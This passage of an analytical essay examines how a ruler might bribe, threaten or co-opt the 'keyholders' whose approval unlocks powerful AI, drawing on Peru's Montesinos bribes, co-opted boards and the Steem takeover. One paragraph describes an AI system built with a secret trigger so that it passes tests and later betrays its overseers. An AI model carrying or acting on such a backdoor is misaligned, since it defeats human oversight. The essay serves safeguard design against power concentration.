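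Great wealth does help the ruler, however. If the unlocked system raised his budget to $10 billion a year, the $200 million he owed would be 2% of one year's revenue, and he might pay it to avoid making enemies. The keyholders also don't have to be certain that he will pay. To someone who cares only about the average outcome, a one-in-ten chance of $400 million is worth as much as a guaranteed $40 million. A ruler who expected to be this rich could therefore offset the keyholders' distrust by promising them more.

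### Threats

The ruler could also threaten keyholders. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, model a pressure group that can both bribe and punish an official. The title, Spanish for "silver or lead?", is the question Colombian drug cartels put to judges. Like the threat of dismissal, the threat of punishment reduces the bribe needed for approval. If a corrupt act would leave the official worse off by *c* and she expects a punishment of *p* for refusing, a bribe of *c − p* is enough.

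If a threat works, the ruler doesn't have to punish anyone, because he punishes only those who refuse. In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, demanded that 463 mayors resign. Within two months 222 had resigned, and two mayors were dead. Dal Bó and colleagues also count smear campaigns and malicious prosecutions as punishments, and a ruler who controls the prosecutors could use these without openly breaking the law. In their model, threats make corruption more frequent, because it becomes worthwhile for groups with less to gain. Threats also discourage able people from taking public office.

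In *Bribes and bullets*, Lessing (2017) argues that cartels use violence alongside bribes to reduce the amount officials demand, especially where the state cracks down on violent and peaceful traffickers alike. When Brazil began to reserve its harshest measures for violent cartels, the cartels turned to less violent methods. By analogy, a ruler might return to bribing keyholders if the penalties for threatening them were much heavier than those for bribing them, provided that someone independent of him could impose those penalties.

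A ruler's threat is more frightening to a keyholder who expects to be outvoted, so its force depends on how many approvals are required. If all seven keyholders must approve, one who refuses keeps the AI system locked and faces only the ruler's present power. If four approvals are enough, the others could outvote her, and she would then face a ruler who has the unlocked system.

But a ruler who threatens a keyholder also implicitly promises to leave her alone if she obeys. If she thinks he will get rid of her whatever she does, the threat gives her no reason to obey. A ruler who is about to escape every check on his power may find that promise as hard to make believable as a promise of money.

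The ruler can avoid most of these problems by approaching people who share his aims and need no payment, but his aims may change. A keyholder who unlocks an AI system so that he can defeat a foreign enemy cannot stop him from later using it against his opponents at home or against the keyholder herself.

### Could AI hold the ruler to his word?

Acemoglu's argument assumes that nobody can enforce a bargain against the ruler. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) suggests that advanced AI could enforce one. People who disagree could jointly design AI systems to carry out a compromise, then give those systems enough power, including military power, to enforce it. The paper argues that AI-run institutions could pursue a fixed goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Digital storage with error correction would preserve the goal exactly. The institution could regularly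 reset its AI systems to a tested state and have copies check one another's work.

These claims are about what is feasible, not what is likely. They assume that AI can do any task as well and as cheaply as a human, and that it can be made to reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this part of the argument than of the rest. The very long durations also require an institution that nobody else is strong enough to overthrow. Keyholders would need only a few decades, which is much easier to achieve.

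A ruler might, for example, build a system that paid each keyholder $4 million a year and protected her from arrest, whatever he ordered later, while he kept control over everything else. The bargain that failed for lack of trust could then succeed, which would harm the public. But the same technology could make an AI system refuse unlawful orders. If it existed before the keyholders voted, the public might need them less.

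A ruler could bind himself in this way only if he could not later retrain the system to drop the commitment. Patell and Guest note that such retraining is cheap for anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The ruler could agree that nobody may retrain the system without the keyholders' consent. This would give them a veto again, though it would protect only their own bargain.

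### What keyholders would have to check

Patell and Guest list what a rival country would have to verify before relying on a promise built into AI, and most of the list also applies to keyholders. Keyholders would need to know that the system they had inspected would keep the bargain and that nobody would modify it afterwards. Its successors would have to inherit the commitment, which is hard to guarantee when AI systems help design the next generation. Keyholders would also need to know that the ruler had no other powerful system hidden elsewhere, which might mean tracking most of the country's computing power. The ruler might also use the approved system to invent a weapon that worked without it.

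Testing can establish some of this. Finnveden and colleagues propose running an AI system through simulated crises that it cannot tell from real ones, and examining its internal computations for signs of other goals. They acknowledge that some inputs are easy to recognise but practically impossible for testers to produce, such as the factors of a very large number. A system could behave well in every test and then betray the keyholders when it received such an input. The ruler's engineers could build in a secret signal of this kind, and five officials would have to rely on outside experts to look for it, whom the ruler might also bribe.

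*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification as a way to give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. A government that detects a violation can retaliate, but keyholders who unlocked the system and then caught the ruler breaking a promise might have no way to respond. Their checks before the vote would therefore have to be nearly conclusive.

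A commitment for a limited time may be more realistic. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that bind AI chips to rules for a fixed period. Even the chips' owner could not revoke the rules, and the devices could prove to others that the commitment was in force. Patell and Guest report that the technology might take several years to develop.

Suppose such devices shut down the ruler's AI systems unless each of the five keyholders received her $4 million every year for ten years. Those payments would be worth about $26 million to each keyholder, who wants $40 million, so the ruler would have to pay her the other $14 million in advance. His total cost in the first year would be about $90 million, which he could just afford. If the devices guaranteed only five years of payments, it would be about $138 million, more than his whole budget. The keyholders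 would still have to make sure that he had no other chips.

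## What happened where a few people held a real check?

Vladimiro Montesinos, the secret-police chief who largely ran Peru in the 1990s, kept records of what he paid people who could have restrained the government. No court would have enforced these bargains. Studies of company boards and of a blockchain takeover in 2020 also provide evidence about what happens to a check when a powerful person can influence who holds it. None of these cases involved AI.

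### What Montesinos paid

Alberto Fujimori, a political novice, won Peru's presidency in 1990 and made Montesinos his adviser and unofficial head of the intelligence service. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) examines the bribes Montesinos paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main goal was to get Fujimori re-elected to a third term.

Montesinos demanded signed receipts and filmed many of his meetings. He could use the tapes against anyone who might turn on him, including Fujimori, who could not safely dismiss him. In September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, obtained one of the tapes and played it at a press conference. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, to switch sides. More tapes became public later, and a room in Peru's Congress eventually held over 1,600. McMillan and Zoido combined the available transcripts with receipts,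 testimony and press reports.

| Who took the bribes | Typical amount per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 to secure a majority in Congress |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges, partly a guess |
| The three largest private television channels | About $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million for all channels |

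McMillan and Zoido conclude that a television owner typically received about 100 times as much as a politician, and that judges received slightly less than politicians. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, received $1.5 million a month, 100 times Kouri's $15,000, but Channel 2 received $500,000, only 33 times as much as Kouri. The judges' figures are the least certain. In another version of the paper from the same month, McMillan and Zoido put Supreme Court judges at around $25,000 a month, because they treated some sums as monthly payments when they may cover several payments. Even at that rate, Channel 2 received 20 times as much as a Supreme Court judge.

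Montesinos also paid five members of Fujimori's own party in Congress $20,000 a month each, the same as the average for the nine opposition defectors whose monthly payments are on record. McMillan and Zoido suggest that Fujimori had to buy support because he had entered politics without a party. A ruler's allies on a panel of keyholders might also expect payment, even if they would have approved his plans anyway.

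To keep people to their bargains, Montesinos usually paid monthly, so that anyone who defected would lose future income. His contract with Channel 2 required him to pay at the start of each month. In return, the channel let him review every news programme before it aired. It also gave him a letter of credit for the same amount, which he would destroy once the channel had done as he asked. Either side could also ruin the other by exposing the deal. These methods suited services he needed every month, unlike a one-time favour such as unlocking an AI system.

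### Why television cost so much more

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos could choose whom to bribe from the 69 opposition members, and he paid twelve to change parties and another five to stay in theirs and inform on their colleagues. The twelve defectors gave him two more votes than he needed, so he could lose any one of them and keep his majority. He therefore had little reason to meet a high demand from any of them, although he did negotiate, and one congresswoman got $50,000 a month after three weeks of talks.

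He had a similar advantage over the judges. By 1997, 73% of them held provisional posts, from which the government could dismiss them. He could often steer a sensitive case in the lower courts to a friendly judge, and in the Supreme Court he needed only three of the five votes. Judges were plausibly cheap to bribe because they were easy to replace or avoid. But we can't confirm this by comparing the bribes paid to provisional and secure judges, because the list of bribes identifies only one judge as provisional.

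Television owners were harder to replace, but the government could still do it. In 1997 Channel 2, whose majority owner was Baruch Ivcher, reported that intelligence agents had been tortured and that Montesinos's income far exceeded his salary. The government stripped Ivcher, who was born in Israel, of his Peruvian citizenship, and with it his right to own a channel. A compliant judge then gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Two judges connected with the case appear in the bribe receipts, one for $5,000 and the other for two payments of $3,000. Ivcher later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe six months before he lost his citizenship.

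So Montesinos could use a check he had bought cheaply to remove one that was expensive to buy. But removing Ivcher provoked demonstrations in Lima, a resolution of condemnation in the US House of Representatives and a case before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose jurisdiction Fujimori then rejected. McMillan and Zoido argue that this reaction gave the other owners bargaining power, because Montesinos would pay an owner a great deal to avoid a repeat.

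Montesinos also needed every widely watched channel. He could pass a law with a majority of Congress, but one major channel could expose him even if all the others stayed silent. Each owner was therefore like a keyholder on a panel that requires unanimity. In McMillan and Zoido's bargaining model, people with this power can each demand a share of everything the ruler stands to gain, while politicians and judges get only a little more than the value they place on their reputations.

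Some channels received more than others, which the need to hold every channel does not explain. Channel 4 received three times as much as Channel 2, and the recorded payment to the smaller Channel 9 was $50,000, for dismissing two journalists. Audience size probably explains much of this difference. McMillan and Zoido argue that television was dangerous because it could show citizens that the government had broken the rules and let each of them know that everyone else had seen it. People are more willing to join a protest when they expect others to join too.

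The owners' wealth may account for part of the gap. Judges took bribes worth two or three times their official salaries. If $500,000 a month was also three times the usual income of Channel 2's owners, they normally earned about $170,000 a month between them, which is not absurd for the owners of a national broadcaster. McMillan and Zoido give no figures for owners' incomes, so they cannot measure how much wealth mattered. They doubt that wealth is the whole explanation, partly because the channels were deep in debt. Channels 2 and 4 owed one bank $13 million or $14 million, and some observers thought debt was why their owners sold out.

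The evidence best supports the owners' bargaining power as an explanation, because Montesinos clearly had substitutes for politicians and judges but not for the main channels. It does not show how much of the hundredfold gap came from that power rather than from wealth or audience size.

### How the regime fell

Montesinos had not bought Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of viewers. It belonged to *El Comercio*, a financially sound newspaper that one family had controlled since 1898. McMillan and Zoido think that the family may have valued its reputation too highly to sell, or that Montesinos may have thought the channel too small to matter. He had dismissed the newspaper because it printed only 80,000 copies.

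Channel N showed the Kouri tape over and over. Montesinos, the secret-police chief, warned the other channels' owners that they would fall with him, but they began to broadcast it too, perhaps because too many people already knew about it. Kouri went on television to claim that the $15,000 was a personal loan from Montesinos. The government collapsed three and a half months after winning an election widely regarded as rigged. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax, and Montesinos was arrested in Venezuela.

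The bribes are an imperfect guide to what it would cost to bribe keyholders. They come from one country and one buyer, and they show what people accepted, which may have been more than the minimum they would have taken. The data don't show what it would have taken to bribe people who refused, like Ivcher. Montesinos was buying votes, rulings and silence, and an official might demand much more to approve using an AI army against the public.

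### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

A company's board of directors can dismiss its chief executive, so directors resemble a winning coalition more closely than keyholders who can only veto an action do. But chief executives often influence who joins the board. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) call directors "co-opted" if they joined after the current chief executive took office, and use the co-opted share of the board to measure this influence. Their sample covers about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies from 1996 to 2010. The average board had about ten members, 47% of them co-opted.

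Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company's shares do badly. Coles and colleagues compared each company with itself over time and found that this link was almost two-thirds weaker when co-option was one standard deviation above average. On a ten-person board, that means about eight co-opted directors instead of five. When every director was co-opted, the link almost disappeared. The same increase in co-option went with 7% higher pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 a year. Pay did not become more closely tied to performance, so the extra money does not look like compensation for taking more risk.

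The dismissal result depends on a crude measure. Companies often describe a dismissal as voluntary, so Coles and colleagues counted every departure before the age of 60 as forced. That count includes people who left for a better job and misses older executives whom the board pushed out. In the same regressions, departures before 60 were more common overall at companies whose boards had more co-opted directors, so the result shows only that bad performance made less difference to whether chief executives left.

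The effect held even among legally independent directors. American rules treat directors as independent if they are not employees and have no significant business ties to the company. By this standard, 69% of the directors in the sample were independent, but about half of those had joined the board under the current chief executive. Boards with more of these newer independent directors monitored less strictly, while those with more independent directors who predated the chief executive monitored more strictly, even though the earlier directors had generally taken part in hiring him.

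It is unclear why the newer directors were more lenient. They may have felt grateful, or the chief executive may have favoured people who already agreed with him. Selectorate theory suggests another possible reason, which is that directors who have kept their seats through one change of chief executive have more reason to expect to survive another, so they have less to lose by dismissing the current one.

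Companies that perform well might both pay their chief executives more and let them choose directors, in which case co-option would not be causing the higher pay. To test this, Coles and colleagues used a 2002 change in stock exchange rules that required most directors of listed companies to be independent. Companies that fell short usually complied by adding independent directors. These directors joined after the chief executive, so a rule meant to strengthen boards increased co-option. In this test, the effect on pay remained clear, the effect on dismissal was in the same direction but only weakly significant, and the effect on investment was no longer significant.

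Some later research is more favourable to co-opted directors. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* confirms that their companies tie pay and dismissal less closely to performance, but finds that these companies innovate more, apparently because managers worry less about losing their jobs if a risky project fails. *Co-opted Directors and Board Effectiveness* finds that boards were less effective when they had more co-opted men, but not when they had more co-opted women. It measures effectiveness by how often a board met, which is weak evidence of whether directors would stand up to a chief executive.

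If a panel of seven keyholders had the average board's level of co-option, the ruler would have appointed about three of them, one fewer than a 4-of-7 rule requires. At one standard deviation above average, he would have appointed five or six. The board studies suggest that such appointees would be more lenient towards him on average, but don't show that they would approve a crime. Company directors mostly decide questions about money, and a director who tolerates a chief executive's poor results might still refuse to help a ruler seize a country.

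### How Steem's operators lost their posts in an hour

Steem is a blockchain, a shared database maintained by many computers, that hosts a social network where users earn digital tokens for popular posts. Twenty elected operators maintain the database and make its rules, and a twenty-first place rotates among less popular candidates. Changing a rule takes 17 approvals. Token holders can vote for operators at any time, and their voting power is proportional to the number of tokens they have locked up for the purpose.

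On 14 February 2020, the chairman of Steemit, the company that had launched the Steem blockchain, announced that he had sold the company to Justin Sun, founder of the rival blockchain TRON (The Block, *Tron takeover?*). The sale included tokens that Steemit had created for itself at the start. *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) estimates these at about 20% of the supply, while *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations governed by token votes, puts Sun's holding at 30%. Steemit had promised not to vote with its tokens, but Sun had made no such promise. Steem's operators changed the software so that five accounts linked to the company could neither transfer tokens nor vote.

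Sun could have tried to persuade 17 of the operators to reverse the change. Instead, on 2 March, his candidates replaced all twenty within an hour and immediately lifted the restrictions. Steemit's own tokens could not be used to vote, but the cryptocurrency exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex voted for Sun's candidates with the large numbers of tokens they held, mostly on behalf of their customers.

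The voting rule made a complete replacement easy. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues explain in *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* that each holder could vote for up to 30 candidates, and each vote carried the holder's full weight. The largest united group of voters could therefore fill all twenty seats, even if a slightly smaller group opposed it.

A stricter limit on votes would have protected the original operators better. They needed only four seats to prevent the 17 approvals required to lift the freeze. The figures below show how many tokens an attacker would need to win 17 seats if the defenders all voted for the same four candidates, every vote carried full weight, and holders could split their tokens among several accounts.

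| Candidates each account may vote for | Attacker's tokens needed, compared with the defenders' |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | More than 4.25 times as many |
| 10 | More than 1.7 times as many |
| 17 or more | Just over the same number |

With 30 votes, the attacker can give full support to all 17 of his candidates. If he has only one vote, he must divide his tokens among the 17, while the defenders divide theirs among four. Lowering the vote limit below four adds no protection, because both sides then lose votes in the same proportion. Jeong (2020) likewise finds in *Centralized Decentralization* that allowing fewer votes makes a takeover more expensive only up to a point.

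The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020) reported the next day that the exchanges Binance and Huobi had denied taking bribes and withdrawn their votes. Steemit's lead blockchain developer and head of communications resigned. According to ForkLog, Sun denied that he had meant to take over the network and called the operators "malicious hackers". In CoinDesk's *Steem Community Mobilizes Popular Vote in Battle With Justin Sun*, he defended his actions as a matter of private property. He had some reason to complain, since he had bought the tokens and the operators froze them before he had used them to vote.

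The withdrawal came too late to restore the old operators. Their replacements had already lifted the freeze, so Sun could vote with Steemit's own tokens. Li and colleagues found that within two months, all the leading operators from before the takeover had stopped producing blocks, the batches of new records added to the database. Only one of the twenty operators who took their places had produced blocks before.

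Modern Consensus' *Huobi, Binance Steemed at Justin Sun Hive Takeover* reports that on 17 March leading developers and users announced Hive, a copy of the blockchain without Steemit's original tokens. Binance and Huobi supported it. The split took place three days later, and 25 of the 27 leading operators continued their work on Hive. By Li and colleagues' measures, power was more widely spread on Hive than on Steem after the takeover, but less widely than on Steem before it.

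The operators of another blockchain, EOSIO, succeeded in a similar dispute the following year. The company that had launched EOSIO planned to transfer about 6% of the token supply to another firm, and the operators blocked the company from controlling those tokens. Nobody replaced the operators, although EOSIO also let each holder vote for 30 candidates. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues attribute the outcome to EOSIO's greater resistance to takeovers. The smaller holding may also have helped.

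Steem tied voting power to wealth, and few governments would choose keyholders that way. But a ruler who could fill every seat on a panel at once would have the same advantage as Sun, however many approvals the panel required. Keyholders who lost control of AI weapons also could not copy them and carry on elsewhere, as Steem's users did with Hive.

### Where the cases agree and differ

In all three cases, a powerful person benefited from influencing who held the check. Fujimori's government could dismiss most judges, chief executives helped choose their directors, and Sun replaced every operator. Formal rules offered limited protection. Requiring 17 approvals did not slow Sun down, and requiring more independent directors gave some chief executives a larger share of newcomers on their boards.

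Money played a different part in each case. Montesinos bribed most of the people he needed. Sun spent heavily to acquire Steemit, but there is no evidence that he paid any of the original operators, and the exchanges denied that he had bribed them. The research on boards measures what chief executives received, not what they gave directors in return. Only the Peruvian case includes actual prices, so we cannot estimate how much a keyholder would cost from the other two.

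Legal authority was a poor guide to how much trouble someone could cause. Peru's television owners had no veto over the government, yet Montesinos paid them far more than he paid the judges who could rule against it. Steem's operators could not protect their own positions, even though they had the power to freeze a fortune.

Exposure also had different consequences. The Kouri tape brought down Peru's government because citizens and politicians could still turn against it. Sun acted openly, and the outcry drove away staff, allies and many of Steem's users. He kept control of the blockchain because his opponents lacked the votes to remove his operators.

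## How well has selectorate theory stood up to testing?

Researchers have mostly tested selectorate theory by comparing countries. Leaders who depend on larger coalitions tend to provide more public goods, but it is hard to tell whether this is due to the size of the coalition or to democracy in general. There is much less evidence for the loyalty norm, which is the theory's reason for expecting keyholders drawn from a large pool to stay loyal for smaller rewards.

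### How to measure a winning coalition

Nobody can count the people most rulers depend on, so *The Logic of Political Survival*, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, estimates W from each country's institutions, mainly using Polity, a dataset that scores how democratic countries are. Clarke and Stone (2006) explain the scoring in a long draft of their critique of the book. A country gets a point for each of four conditions: the government is not a military regime, the leader does not inherit office, the leader does not win it in an unopposed election, and stable political groups compete for influence. Dividing the total by four gives a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

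The measure of S is even simpler. A country gets the lowest score if it has no legislature, a middle score if it has an appointed one, and the highest score if it has an elected one.

These scores are based on rules, so two dictatorships with the same rules get the same score even if one dictator needs the support of 5 generals and the other needs 500 party officials. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues called their measures "crude and primitive" but thought them good enough to show whether politics broadly follows the theory.

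The book reported that people lived nearly 13.5 years longer in countries with the largest coalitions than in those with the smallest, and that corruption was lower. On seven-point scales of civil liberties and political rights, the difference was four to six points. In the book's hypothetical example, two societies both start with an income of $2,000 per person. After a century, the one with a large coalition has $23,627 per person, while the other still has $2,000.

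According to the Independent Institute's review of the book, autocrats also stay in office about twice as long as democratic leaders. This fits the theory, but term limits and regular elections would shorten democratic leaders' time in office even if the theory were wrong about supporters' loyalty.

### Coalition size or democracy?

The score for W has a correlation of 0.8 with how democratic a country is, so any benefit of democracy, such as a free press or a tradition of public service, could look like an effect of coalition size. The book tried to separate the effects of coalition size from the other effects of democracy, but *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) showed that the book's method did not do so.

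The usual way to separate the effects of W and democracy is a regression that includes both W and the democracy score. W's estimated effect then reflects only differences that the democracy score cannot account for. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead predicted each country's democracy score from W and S, and included only the part that this prediction missed. Their estimate for W therefore included everything W shared with democracy, just as if they had left democracy out. They did the same with national income.

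The resulting error from each control variable equals the amount by which that variable rises with W, multiplied by its effect on the outcome. The book's regression implied that countries with the largest coalitions saved 12.6 percentage points more of their income than those with the smallest. National income inflated this estimate by 3.69 × 6.24, or about 23.0 points, and democracy lowered it by 1.01 × 7.74, or about 7.8 points. Correcting both errors changes the estimate to −2.6 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

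Clarke and Stone re-estimated many of the book's other results. The table shows the estimated difference between countries with the highest and lowest coalition scores.

| Outcome | Original estimate | Controlling for democracy and income |
|---|---|---|
| Political rights, on a seven-point scale | 5.9 points higher | 1.2 points higher |
| Life expectancy | 13.5 years longer | 2.7 years longer |
| Illiteracy | 36 percentage points lower | 13 percentage points lower |
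| Corruption index, where higher means cleaner | 4.9 points higher | 0.7 points higher, not distinguishable from zero |
| Government spending, as a share of the economy | 2.3 percentage points higher | 4.5 percentage points lower |

Clarke and Stone checked 70 of the book's results and found that 28 were no longer statistically significant and another five were significant in the opposite direction. They conclude that the broad pattern of evidence reported in the book does not exist. That seems too strong, since 37 results held up, including most of those on health and education. But many of the 37 were much smaller than the book had reported, and the results that failed included some that its authors considered especially important, on civil liberties, peace and economic growth.

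The corrected estimates may also understate the effect of coalition size. If larger coalitions make countries richer, and richer people live longer, holding income constant hides part of the benefit. Holding the democracy score constant creates a similar problem, because three of the four components of W also come from Polity.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the statistical criticism and ran new tests that controlled only for the elements of democracy that are not part of W, the measure of coalition size. Coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of them, it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

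The reply makes a good case that the institutions in the W score matter, but it is less convincing about why, because two explanations predict the same statistics. Contested elections might improve government because leaders have to buy the loyalty of more people, as the theory holds, or because voters learn more about their leaders and come to expect better.

### Can the theory tell one autocracy from another?

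Ryan Kennedy's *Survival and Accountability* (2009) also questioned the indicators more generally. Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson (2015) asked whether an autocracy's formal rules determine its selectorate and winning coalition at all. For example, a ruling party's statutes may let a central committee choose the leader, while the leader really depends on a few security chiefs. If formal rules don't determine these groups, the theory may separate democracies from autocracies without explaining much about how autocracies differ.

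The researchers who proposed the theory have since developed a finer measure of W, using data from V-Dem, a project that surveys experts on each country's politics. The measure combines how independent the election authority is, how independent opposition parties are, how hard it is to form a party, and whether power passes through a family, an army or a single party. It averages the four with equal weight and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1, which gives thousands of possible scores instead of five.

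In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) compared their indicator with eight common indicators of regime type on 30 measures of government policy. Theirs generally predicted policy better, even among nondemocracies. This is the best answer so far to the charge that the theory cannot tell autocracies apart, although the new indicator still doesn't count supporters.

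### Weaker evidence for the loyalty norm

The original data were poorly suited to testing whether a larger selectorate lets a leader spend less on keeping supporters loyal, because the scores for the size of the winning coalition (W) and for its size relative to the selectorate (W/S) had a correlation of 0.99.

The score for S did no better when Clarke and Stone looked at it separately. The theory predicts that governments with larger selectorates spend less. But even with the book's own method, countries with the highest score for S spent 3.1 percentage points more of their national income than those with the lowest, and the corrected difference was 4.4 points. Since the score records only whether a country has an elected legislature, the difference may simply reflect a preference among elected legislators for higher spending.

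Clarke and Stone also tried a more direct measure of W/S, which the political scientist G. Bingham Powell had developed for other purposes. It is the share of the electorate that voted for the parties that formed the government, and it covers 20 democracies between 1967 and 1994. Of 32 results, two supported the theory, ten contradicted it, 17 were not statistically significant, and three had too little data to judge.

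These results count against the theory's claims about democracies, but we can learn little from them about a dictator's inner circle. The loyalty norm should be weak in a democracy, where leaders rely more on public goods and supporters lose less if they drop out of the coalition. A government may also win more votes than it needs, so its vote share may be larger than the minimum coalition.

The abstract of the 2008 reply defends W but makes no claim for S or W/S, and the newer studies of leaders' tenure and coups leave S out of their regressions. So S and the ratio have fared worse than W, though partly because the measures of S are so poor. The prediction that a larger pool lowers the rewards needed to keep keyholders loyal therefore depends almost entirely on the model.

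### Rewards over a leader's time in office

The prediction that leaders give less as their supporters become more secure has more evidence behind it. Melnick and colleagues tested it with data on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019, or 6,929 country-years. They added together scores for public goods, freedom of assembly and private goods (measured by corruption). Between a leader's first and tenth years, the total fell by 13% of a standard deviation. Raising the coalition score from 0.4 to 0.8, roughly from the 25th to the 70th percentile, increased the total by about one standard deviation.

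The total is a simple sum, so the estimated increase can be divided among its components, and freedom of assembly accounts for about four-fifths of it. A measure of W that depends on how freely opposition parties can operate is bound to correlate with freedom of assembly, so the increase is weaker evidence that leaders are buying loyalty than it seems from the total.

The fall in rewards over time could also reflect differences between leaders who last and those who do not. To check this, Melnick and colleagues compared each leader only with the same leader in other years. The declines in freedom of assembly and freedom from torture remained significant. The other effects did not, though they were still in the predicted direction. The test is demanding because the average leader lasts only about four years.

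They got similar results when they replaced W with the Polity democracy score. In the online material for their book *Anticipating Instability*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith likewise report few important differences when they use Polity. This suggests the findings don't depend on one measure, but also leaves open whether coalition size or democracy explains them.

### When coups are most likely

The theory predicts more coups in mid-sized coalitions because they serve their members worst. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, examined this in about 7,400 country-years across 162 countries. For a healthy new leader facing average levels of protest, their estimates imply that the risk of a coup attempt peaks at a coalition score of about 0.47. The yearly risk there is about 11 percentage points higher than at the lowest score and 14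 points higher than at the highest.

The study also comes close to testing whether supporters stay loyal for the sake of future rewards. A dying leader cannot keep rewarding them, so serious illness should make a coup more likely. At a coalition score of 0.5, having a leader who would die of a chronic disease within five years raised the yearly risk of a coup by about six points. But at the lowest scores, illness was estimated to lower the risk, although this effect was only weakly significant. Under the theory, illness should matter a great deal there, because members of small coalitions depend most on private rewards.

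The regression explains only about 3% of the variation in coups, not counting stable differences between countries. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith say they would expect this, because leaders who see a coup coming act to prevent it. That is plausible, but it means that failing to predict coups cannot count against the theory.

They therefore also looked at how leaders respond to danger. The coalition score fell by about 0.04 over the next three years when the estimated risk of a coup was ten percentage points higher, and rose by about 0.014 when the estimated risk of revolution was ten points higher. This fits the theory's prediction that leaders purge insiders they fear and share power more widely when they fear the public. However, the risk estimates are based partly on protest and illness, which could also change a country's institutions in other ways.

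*Coups* (2025), which extends selectorate theory, likewise identifies a small or intermediate coalition, near the size that serves its members worst, as one of three structural conditions that make a coup likely. A panel of keyholders can't be placed on this curve, because a score of 0.47 doesn't correspond to any particular number of people.

Smith's *Three Roads to a Coup* finds that coups are most likely when mass protest is high and growing, when leaders give supporters too little, and when leaders give them more than economic and political conditions would predict. Smith attributes the last case to supporters expecting a purge, since leaders tend to be unusually generous before they shrink the coalition. A keyholder might similarly take a sudden increase in her rewards as a warning. But if both low and high rewards can lead to a coup, the theory is harder to disprove.

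### From countries to a committee of five

The newer measure of coalition size depends on elections, parties and succession, so a country would get the same score with five keyholders, ten or none. The cross-country results therefore cannot show what would happen if a panel doubled in size. They also compare whole political systems, which differ in many ways besides coalition size.

Chance also matters more in a small group. Melnick and colleagues treat the coalition as a continuous mass of people and note that a large but finite coalition would behave in much the same way. If a leader trusts half of all candidates, she will trust about half the members of a coalition of 10,000. With five keyholders chosen at random, there is a 19% chance that she trusts at least four and the same chance that she trusts at most one. Two panels with identical rules could therefore treat the same leader very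 differently.

The theory also assumes that supporters are equal and interchangeable, but real supporters often are not, as the bribes to Peru's television owners showed. Capozza's *When Coups Win* models coups as depending on weapons, command and closeness to the leader, so adding people contributes nothing by itself. Keyholders fit the assumption better in that their votes count equally, but one of them might also command troops or have enough prestige to sway the others.

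Selectorate theory largely leaves out conscience and ideology, which can matter more in a small group. A leader with thousands of supporters can often replace a few who object on principle, but a panel's decision may depend on one or two such people. The model's prices could therefore be far too low for keyholders with strong objections and far too high for those who share the ruler's aims.

Clarke and Stone point out that if selectorate theory were right, institutional incentives would explain most of democracy's benefits, and citizens' attitudes would matter much less. Their results leave more room for attitudes to matter. If shared norms help restrain leaders, the professional culture that keyholders come from may matter as much as the number of people who could replace them.

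The theory has not been tested on AI keyholders, but they would in one way be easier to study than countries, because a panel's rules state exactly how many approvals it needs and who can serve. An experimenter could keep a panel at five members, vary the number of possible replacements, and measure how much a player acting as ruler had to pay to keep the panel loyal. This would directly test the prediction about pool size, although volunteers playing for small sums might behave differently from officials who could go to prison.

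## Which arrangements would make keyholders harder to buy?

Besides raising the number of approvals needed, designers can change who chooses the keyholders, how long they serve, what the ruler learns about their votes, and what happens when they do not answer. Each change makes one of the ruler's tactics harder but leaves others available.

| Arrangement | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
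|---|---|---|
| Appointment by bodies that do not answer to the ruler | Filling the panel with allies | Bribing members later |
| Fixed, non-renewable terms | Rewarding obedience with another term | Offering a job afterwards |
| Consent that expires | Using one approval for ever | Paying for each renewal |
| A default of stopping | Benefiting from empty seats | Using other forces |
| Secret votes | Paying or punishing individual voters | Choosing people whose views are known |
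| Public disclosure of requests | Buying approval quietly | A sudden takeover |
| Approval by several separate bodies | Capturing a single group | Capturing whoever appoints them all |
| Drawing keyholders by lot | Bribing them in advance | Bribing them after the draw |

### Appointment and terms of office

Independent appointment probably matters most, because a ruler who appoints the panel can choose people who need no bribe. Who should be kept away from the appointments depends on who is likely to seize power. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer nonplus, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The figure rests largely on gut estimates. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Nonplus is less worried about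 company leaders, because a company has to get past its own government.

On this view, a head of government should not choose the keyholders for military AI, and a chief executive should not choose those who control access to a company's most dangerous models. Recent American policy on audits takes the opposite approach. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen's *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026), it leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority can receive reports or impose sanctions.

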